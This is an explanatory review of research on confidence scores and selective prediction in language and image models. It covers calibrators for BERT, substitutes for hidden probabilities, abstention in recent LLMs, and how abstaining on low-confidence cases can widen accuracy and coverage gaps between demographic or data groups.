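The obvious confidence score is the probability that BERT assigns to its top answer. This probability was lower on questions from outside SQuAD, but it didn't fall as much as accuracy did. When it was 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on outside questions. BERT was underconfident on SQuAD partly because the test accepts several answers to a question, while the training data has only one. In a mixed test, an outside answer at 0.6 ranks above a SQuAD answer at 0.55, even though the SQuAD answer is much more likely to be right. When the test contained only SQuAD questions or only outside questions, the top probability did about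 as well as the method that Kamath and colleagues propose.

### A second model that predicts mistakes

Rescaling BERT's probabilities would leave their order unchanged, so Kamath and colleagues train a second model, as in the 2015 paper, to predict whether BERT's answer is right. This model, which they call a calibrator, is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Its seven features are the passage length, the answer length and BERT's five highest probabilities. They train it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT had not trained on and 1,600 questions from the known outside dataset.

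Passage length helps the calibrator because long passages contain more possible answers, and because typical lengths differ between datasets, so length partly indicates where a question comes from. Without this feature, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%.

The error AUC in the table is the area under the curve of error against coverage, so lower is better.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Error AUC |
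|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% | 20.54 |
| Top probability, after also training BERT on the known outside data | 51.8% | 22.8% | 19.61 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% | 19.27 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and known outside data | 56.1% | 29.4% | 18.47 |
| Perfect ranking of the original BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% | 9.64 |

BERT's accuracy determines the ceiling in the last row. BERT answers about 60% of the mixed questions correctly, so even a perfect ranking can maintain 80% accuracy only up to a coverage of 60/80, or 75%. At 80% accuracy, the full calibrator closes 29% of the gap between the coverage achieved with the top probability and this ceiling. At 90% accuracy, it closes less than a fifth of the corresponding gap.

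Most of the improvement came from having a calibrator at all, rather than from the outside data that the paper emphasizes. Training a calibrator on SQuAD alone added 5.4 points of coverage at 80% accuracy, and the outside data added another 2.4. Still, outside data is better used to train the calibrator than to train BERT further.

Kamath and colleagues also ran BERT 30 times, with different random parts of the network switched off, and averaged the probabilities. Averaging alone reached 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy, slightly more than the calibrator. A calibrator that used the averaged probabilities reached 60.0%. Averaging takes 30 times as much computation as a single run and requires access to the model's internals.

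### Limits of the calibrator

The calibrator beat the top probability in all 20 pairings, but by more when the two outside datasets were similar. The gains were largest when the pair was TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use snippets from the web. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. A developer therefore has to guess roughly what kind of unfamiliar questions users will ask.

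If the developer can get labelled examples of the target questions, it is better to use them to train BERT than to train a calibrator. Training BERT on them gave an error AUC of 16.35, compared with 17.87 for the calibrator.

The calibrator was also poor at spotting questions that the passage doesn't answer. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds such questions to the original set, using low confidence to mark a question as unanswerable scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always choosing the more common outcome. These questions look like ordinary SQuAD questions, so passage length and BERT's probabilities do little to help identify them.

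The tests counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched a reference answer, so they marked some acceptable answers wrong. Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the most overconfident errors with NewsQA as the known dataset and TriviaQA as the unknown one. In 62 of them, the answer was a valid alternative or differed slightly in where it began or ended. With HotpotQA as the unknown dataset, the figure was 34%. The real accuracy on the answered questions is therefore higher than the reported 80%, and the calibrator learned partly from wrong labels.

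Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) reached a more negative conclusion in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*. They compared several methods on 17 datasets for answering questions, detecting duplicate questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. No method was consistently and considerably better than using the model's top probability. Every method did worse on data designed to trick the model, perhaps because patterns that signal a mistake in ordinary data no longer hold there.

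This conflicts with the 2020 result less than it seems to. Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on familiar data, so they did not test the version that uses known outside data. They also scored familiar and unfamiliar data separately, and Kamath and colleagues had likewise found almost no advantage from a calibrator when the two were not mixed. Together, the two papers suggest that a calibrator is worth training when a system receives a mixture of inputs and the same probability corresponds to different accuracy on different kinds of input.

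### Language models that hide their probabilities

These methods all use the model's probabilities, which the companies behind the strongest language models of 2023 did not release. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) looked for substitutes, using 12 sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and physics.

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, the simplest substitute is to ask it for a confidence between 0 and 1. GPT-4 answered 0.9 on half of all questions and used only eight different values, so a threshold could not separate many of its answers. Llama 2, an open model whose probabilities anyone can read, produced 1,456 different values on the same datasets.

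Shrivastava and colleagues therefore kept GPT-4's answers and took the confidence scores from Llama 2. AUC here is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, so higher is better. Random confidence scores would give an AUC equal to the model's accuracy, 73.5% for GPT-4.

| Confidence score for GPT-4's answers | Accuracy AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% |
| Llama 2's probability for its own answer | 82.1% |
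| GPT-4's stated confidence, with Llama 2 breaking ties | 83.0% |
| 60% GPT-4's stated confidence, 40% Llama 2's probability | 83.4% |

A weaker model's doubts can be useful even though Llama 2's probability is for its own answer, which may differ from GPT-4's. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to the two models finding similar questions hard. Llama 2 can be unsure about a difficult question without being able to answer it, and GPT-4 is more likely to get that question wrong too. The correlation between which questions GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got right was 0.39, compared with 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter version, which was a worse substitute.

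The same explanation implies that Llama 2's probabilities don't help detect mistakes that only GPT-4 makes. Replacing GPT-4's scores entirely with those probabilities also improved the ranking only slightly, raising the average AUROC from 65.0% to 65.7%. Mixing the two raised it to 69.9%. Most of the benefit for GPT-4 seems to come from distinguishing among the many answers it had rated 0.9.

Llama 2's own probabilities gave an AUC 10.7 points higher than its stated confidence. Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that developers should release their models' probabilities, since another model's probabilities only partly replace them.

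### Comparing questions in pairs

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, get finer scores without using probabilities. They show a model two questions with its own answers and ask which one it is more confident about. A rating system like the one used in chess then turns many such comparisons into a score for each question.

In the Elo version, every question starts with a score of 1,000. If questions $i$ and $j$ have scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, the predicted probability that the model prefers $i$ is

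$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(s_j-s_i)/K}}$$

where $K$ is a constant. If $i$ wins, its score rises by $K(1-P)$ and the score of $j$ falls by the same amount, so a surprising result changes the scores more than an expected one. Two other rating systems gave similar results.

The test covered five models and 14 multiple-choice datasets. Comparisons raised the accuracy AUC by an average of 3.5 points over asking the model directly for its confidence. They also beat repeated sampling, where the model answers the same question many times and a formula combines the answers and stated confidences, by an average of 1.7 points. Much of that gain came from Llama 3.1 405B, which improved by 4.9 points, while the other four models averaged about 0.9. Comparisons did worse than repeated sampling only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.1 points, and that model was already good at stating its confidence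 directly.

In another test, GPT-4o judged which of two questions was harder without seeing its answers. The AUC fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, compared with 84.0% for asking it directly. So a question's difficulty explains part of a model's confidence, as it did with Llama 2 and GPT-4, but seeing the answer adds a lot.

The method needs 5 to 15 comparisons per question and was tested only on multiple-choice questions. Because its scores are relative to the other questions in the pool, they can show that one answer is safer than another, but a user who wants 90% accuracy still needs labelled examples to find the right threshold.

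### Abstention in current models

A language model can also decide for itself whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. GPT-4o became more likely to answer than to abstain once its confidence reached about 77%. To test whether confidence causes abstention, they altered the internal activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B, to make it more or less confident. As a result, its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%.

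GPT-4o, however, did not use its confidence well. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than its abstentions did, with an AUROC of 0.90, so applying an external threshold to them would probably have worked better. The instructions may have contributed, because they warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

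Some, but not all, newer models are more cautious than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well models could match anonymous writing samples to their authors' ages. GPT-4o was right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 0.86, and never abstained. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time with an average confidence of 0.64, and declined to answer in 15 sessions. DeepSeek V4, also a recent model, was highly confident and never abstained.

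Training a separate model to select answers still helps, but unfamiliar questions remain a problem. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a selector to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open model. On TriviaQA, the source of its training data, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among answered questions from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with using the model's own recalibrated confidence. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, 43.0% of the answers the selector let through were marked wrong, and never answering would have scored slightly better under the paper's penalties for mistakes.

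Exact matching was again part of the problem. Terven and colleagues checked a sample by hand, with help from ChatGPT, and found that 40 of the 62 answers marked wrong were acceptable. Correcting these labels brought the NQ-Open score close to, but not above, the score for never answering.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, give a model a record of its past attempts, with its confidence and the outcome of each. For a new task, their method finds the 50 most similar attempts made with similar confidence and computes the share that succeeded. The model then reads some of this record and restates its confidence. The final score is the average of the restated confidence and the share that succeeded.

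They tested four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on nine benchmarks. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of attempts raised the success rate on the rest by an average of 4.8 points. The largest gain was for Gemini 3.5 Flash on AppWorld, a test of multi-step tasks in simulated apps, where success rose from 80.5% to 89.2%. The rate would have been 89.4% if every discarded attempt had been a failure, so nearly all of them were.

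Like the 2020 calibrator, this method depends on relevant past data. Using another model's record on the same tasks lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets, and using records from a different type of task lowered it by a median of 0.08. The record also needs grades from an independent source. When the models graded their own attempts, the scores were worse than with no grades, because the models marked their confident mistakes as successes.

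## How abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups

A model can learn to detect fluid around the lung on a chest X-ray by looking for the fluid itself or for a chest tube. Doctors commonly treat the condition by inserting a tube, so many X-rays that show fluid also show one. A model that relies on the tube does well on average but misses the fluid in patients who have no tube. These patients may be undiagnosed and untreated, so they are the ones who most need a correct answer.

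The link between tubes and fluid is a spurious correlation because it helps predict the label in the training data, but a tube is not part of what the label means. Jones, Sagawa, Koh, Kumar and Liang (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention can raise a model's average accuracy while doing little for patients who don't fit such a correlation, or even making its answers about them less accurate, although abstention is meant to screen out likely errors.

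### Three patterns in five datasets

Jones and colleagues chose five datasets where earlier work had found spurious correlations. They formed groups by combining the label with the spurious attribute. For example, one X-ray group is patients with fluid but no support device, such as a chest tube. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Usual worst group | Worst-group accuracy as the model abstains more |
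|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person in the photo blond? | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Is this a waterbird or a landbird? | Background | Waterbirds on land | Moves both ways |
| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lung? | Support device | Fluid, no device | Moves both ways |
| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it | Moves both ways |
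| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Negation words | "Neither", with negation words | Rises slowly |

Several of these groups are rare in training. In CelebA, 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos show blond men, and in Waterbirds, 56 of the 4,795 show waterbirds on land.

Jones and colleagues used standard neural networks trained to minimise average loss, without group labels. They tried two confidence scores, the model's top probability and the agreement across ten randomised runs of the model, like those Kamath and colleagues did with BERT. Both scores gave the same patterns, though the second did slightly worse.

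Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On CelebA, however, the model was more likely to be wrong about blond men when it was more confident. On MultiNLI, abstention helped every group, but unequally. When average coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

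### The group-agnostic reference

A group that starts with more errors might stay behind even if abstention treats all groups alike. To test whether this explains the gaps, Jones and colleagues compared each system with a group-agnostic reference. At every threshold, the reference has as many right and as many wrong answers as the real system, but they are drawn at random from all the system's right and wrong answers at full coverage.

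Suppose a system keeps 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The reference keeps those same shares in every group. A group with 50 right and 50 wrong answers would be left with 30 right and 10 wrong, an accuracy of 75%.

Nobody could deploy the reference, because it requires knowing which answers are right. It is also a modest standard, since it does nothing to favour the worst group, yet the real systems did substantially worse than it on that group. The worst group's lower accuracy before abstention therefore can't fully explain the gaps. The confidence scores were also worse at filtering out errors in that group than in the others.

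### Margins and the 50% result

The explanation that Jones and colleagues give depends on a quantity called the margin. For a yes-or-no task, they turn the probability $p$ of the predicted answer into a confidence score, $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is 0.5. The margin is this score with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. At threshold $\tau$, the system gives right answers where the margin is at least $\tau$, gives wrong answers where it is at most $-\tau$, and abstains in between. If $F(m)$ is the fraction of margins at or below $m$, selective accuracy is

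$$A(\tau)=\frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}.$$

Raising the confidence threshold removes both right and wrong answers, starting with those the model is least confident in. Accuracy on the remaining answers rises if this removes a larger fraction of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

The main theorem covers margin distributions that are symmetric about their mean and for which the logarithm of $F$ is concave at or below the mean. Normal and uniform distributions meet these conditions, and so do some distributions with two peaks. For any distribution that meets them, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy at full coverage is above 50%, and decreases it if accuracy at full coverage is below 50%.

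Under the shape condition, raising the confidence threshold by a given amount removes a larger fraction of the remaining answers further out in the tail. When a group's predictions are mostly right, abstention therefore removes wrong answers faster than right ones, because the wrong answers are in the tail. When the predictions are mostly wrong, the right answers are in the tail and are removed faster.

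The table below shows an example with normal margins of variance 1. A threshold of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 88%.

| Group | Mean margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Coverage at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (90% of cases) | 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Minority (10% of cases) | −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |
| Everyone | 0.85 | 79% | 90% | 51% |

The minority's share of all errors rises from about a third at full coverage to 60% at threshold 1, but a developer who sees only the last row would conclude that abstention works well. The group-agnostic reference would have raised the minority's accuracy to 52%.

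CelebA fits the theorem because accuracy on blond men was below 50% to begin with. In Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst groups start above 50%, but their accuracy first rises and then falls as the model abstains more. Their margins are skewed to the left, with a long tail of confident errors. Jones and colleagues extend the theorem to some skewed distributions, but not to a left skew combined with a starting accuracy above 50%. Starting above 50% therefore doesn't guarantee that abstention will keep helping a group.

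### Why gaps widen even when both groups improve

If the minority in the example had a mean margin of 0.2, its accuracy would rise from 58% to 65%. The majority's accuracy would still rise from 84% to 96%, so the gap would grow from 26 points to 31.

Jones and colleagues also prove that if two groups have log-concave margin distributions (a family that includes the normal distribution) and one is a shifted copy of the other, the worse group does no better than the group-agnostic reference at any threshold. The X-ray margins roughly fit these conditions.

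The gap can widen from the first few abstentions, which remove predictions with margins near zero, where right and wrong answers are about equally common. To keep up with the reference, the worst group must have enough of these predictions in proportion to its errors. If it is wrong 40% of the time and everyone else 10%, its density of margins near zero must be at least four times that of the others. With normal margins of equal variance, it is only 2.2 times as high, because the model is too confident in many of the group's errors for a low threshold to catch them. The condition is harder to meet when the initial accuracy gap is larger.

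### Training for the worst group

This suggests closing the gap before adding abstention. Jones and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a training method that Sagawa, Koh and Liang had helped develop. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the largest average loss in any group:

$$\max_g\; E[\text{loss}\mid \text{group } g].$$

Ordinary training can leave large losses on 56 waterbirds if that slightly reduces the loss on thousands of other images. Group DRO prevents this because the waterbirds' loss is the one it has to reduce.

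Models trained with group DRO had much more similar accuracies across groups at full coverage. As they abstained more, worst-group accuracy consistently rose at close to the rate of the group-agnostic reference, though it fell slightly short on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The theory doesn't guarantee this, since selective accuracy depends on the whole margin distribution, and two groups can have the same accuracy but very different margins. In these experiments, group DRO happened to make the margins similar too.

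Two MultiNLI groups still lost accuracy at very low coverage. Jones and colleagues read the 20 examples from those groups with the highest model confidence and found that 17 were mislabeled, so the models may have been more accurate than they appeared.

The main drawback of group DRO is that it requires a group label for every example during training, though not when the model is in use. Before a hospital can train the model this way, it has to know that chest tubes are a problem and record which X-rays show one.

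### Calibration within each group

In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021) looked for a condition that would make abstention help every group. They trained the model's internal features to be "sufficient", meaning that once the features are known, group membership gives no further information about the label. The model's score can then be calibrated within each group.

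If a yes-or-no classifier is calibrated within a group and always picks the likelier answer, its accuracy in that group equals the average confidence of the answers it gives. That accuracy therefore starts at 50% or higher and rises with the confidence threshold for answering. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves a similar result for models that predict numbers. When the features are sufficient, each group's squared error falls as the model abstains more.

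But the guarantee does not cover the groups in the 2021 study by Jones and colleagues, which are defined by the label as well as an attribute. Bu and colleagues define groups by an attribute alone, such as having no support device. Suppose 10% of a set of similar-looking X-rays without support devices show fluid. A calibrated model answers "no fluid" with 0.9 confidence and is right nine times in ten, but it is confidently wrong about every patient in the set who has fluid. To find those patients, the model needs features that distinguish them from the others, or a training objective that penalizes missing them more heavily.

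Bu and colleagues measured gaps in precision, the fraction of positive predictions that are right. On the X-rays, the area between the two groups' precision curves was 0.064 for ordinary training, 0.080 for group DRO and 0.031 for their method. Group DRO improved accuracy for the worst group in one study but widened a precision gap in the other, so the choice of measure matters. On census data, from which they had removed most of the positive examples for one sex, their method cut the gap from 0.220 to 0.021 but also lowered accuracy AUC, where higher is better, from 0.931 to 0.887.

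Some caution about these numbers is warranted because Peters, Crosbie and colleagues (2022) published a reproduction study of the paper under the mark "¬Re", which the journal ReScience C uses for replications that fail at least in part.

### Beyond the original datasets

The five datasets can't show how common the problem is, because Jones and colleagues chose them for their spurious correlations. Two of the correlations were also artificially created or strengthened. The Waterbirds images show birds pasted onto backgrounds, and the X-ray training set was subsampled so that the device matched the diagnosis in 90% of examples.

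Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that match images to text descriptions, without training them on either test dataset. They measured confidence by the margin, which is the gap between a model's two highest class scores. On Waterbirds, the worst group had a clearly higher error rate than under the group-agnostic reference in five of six combinations of model and prompt. On NICO++, a collection of everyday objects in six kinds of setting, no model showed a clear shortfall. The harm can therefore occur in models that weren't trained on skewed bird photos, though it doesn't appear in every dataset with distinct groups.

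Their results also fit the 50% rule. With the names of 200 bird species as the text descriptions, the highest group error for OpenAI's CLIP model fell from 30.6% to 24.0% as target coverage dropped from 90% to 70%. With the same model and images but only "waterbird" and "landbird" as descriptions, it rose from 57.2% to 60.8%.

The same problem arises when language models are used in different languages. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) found that existing abstention methods were on average 8.4% less accurate at deciding when to answer in languages with little training data. On one dataset, the drop reached 20.5%.

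### Controlling error within each group

One response is to give each group its own threshold. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) first set a single threshold to keep a language model's error below a chosen limit. When they changed the mix of groups in the test data, the error exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials.

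The method arranges groups in a tree, for example all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels within each subject. For each group, it picks the loosest confidence threshold at which a statistical upper bound on the error rate stays within the limit. The bounds are strict enough to hold for all groups at once. For a new question, the method first compares the model's confidence with the threshold for the most specific group, then tries broader groups if the confidence is too low.

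On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but coverage was 22 to 37 points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of the two refused every question and the other still had some excess error.

Low error rates are especially hard to certify for small groups. Showing with 95% confidence that five groups all have error rates of at most 10% requires at least 44 answered examples from each group, even if no errors are observed. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence-based abstention penalises small subgroups, and that researchers usually check fairness only for broad ones.

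### Who gets an answer

Some groups would still get fewer answers even if error rates were equal. Jones and colleagues set aside both this inequality and the downsides of abstaining. In tests by Sahoo and colleagues, when the models answered about 80% of Waterbirds images, coverage of the least-answered group was 13 to 22 points below the average. Using the highest class score alone as the confidence score reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but raised overall error by about 2 points. On NICO++, the same change raised error in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points, so neither score is always better.

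How much harm an abstention does depends on what happens next. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines lending and predictions of reoffending under UK law. Loan applicants from groups with sparse credit records are more likely to get uncertain predictions. If the lender withholds those predictions from its staff, these applicants face slower manual reviews and depend more on the judgment of individual loan officers, who can't predict repayment any better than the model can. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a neutral uncertainty threshold can therefore amount to unlawful discrimination. They consider it legally safer to show staff every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, but are unsure whether this leads to better decisions.

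An institution could also abstain on purpose for people it would rather not serve and cite uncertainty as the reason. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of this risk and recommends that developers report results separately by sensitive attribute and document what happens to people whose cases the model declines.
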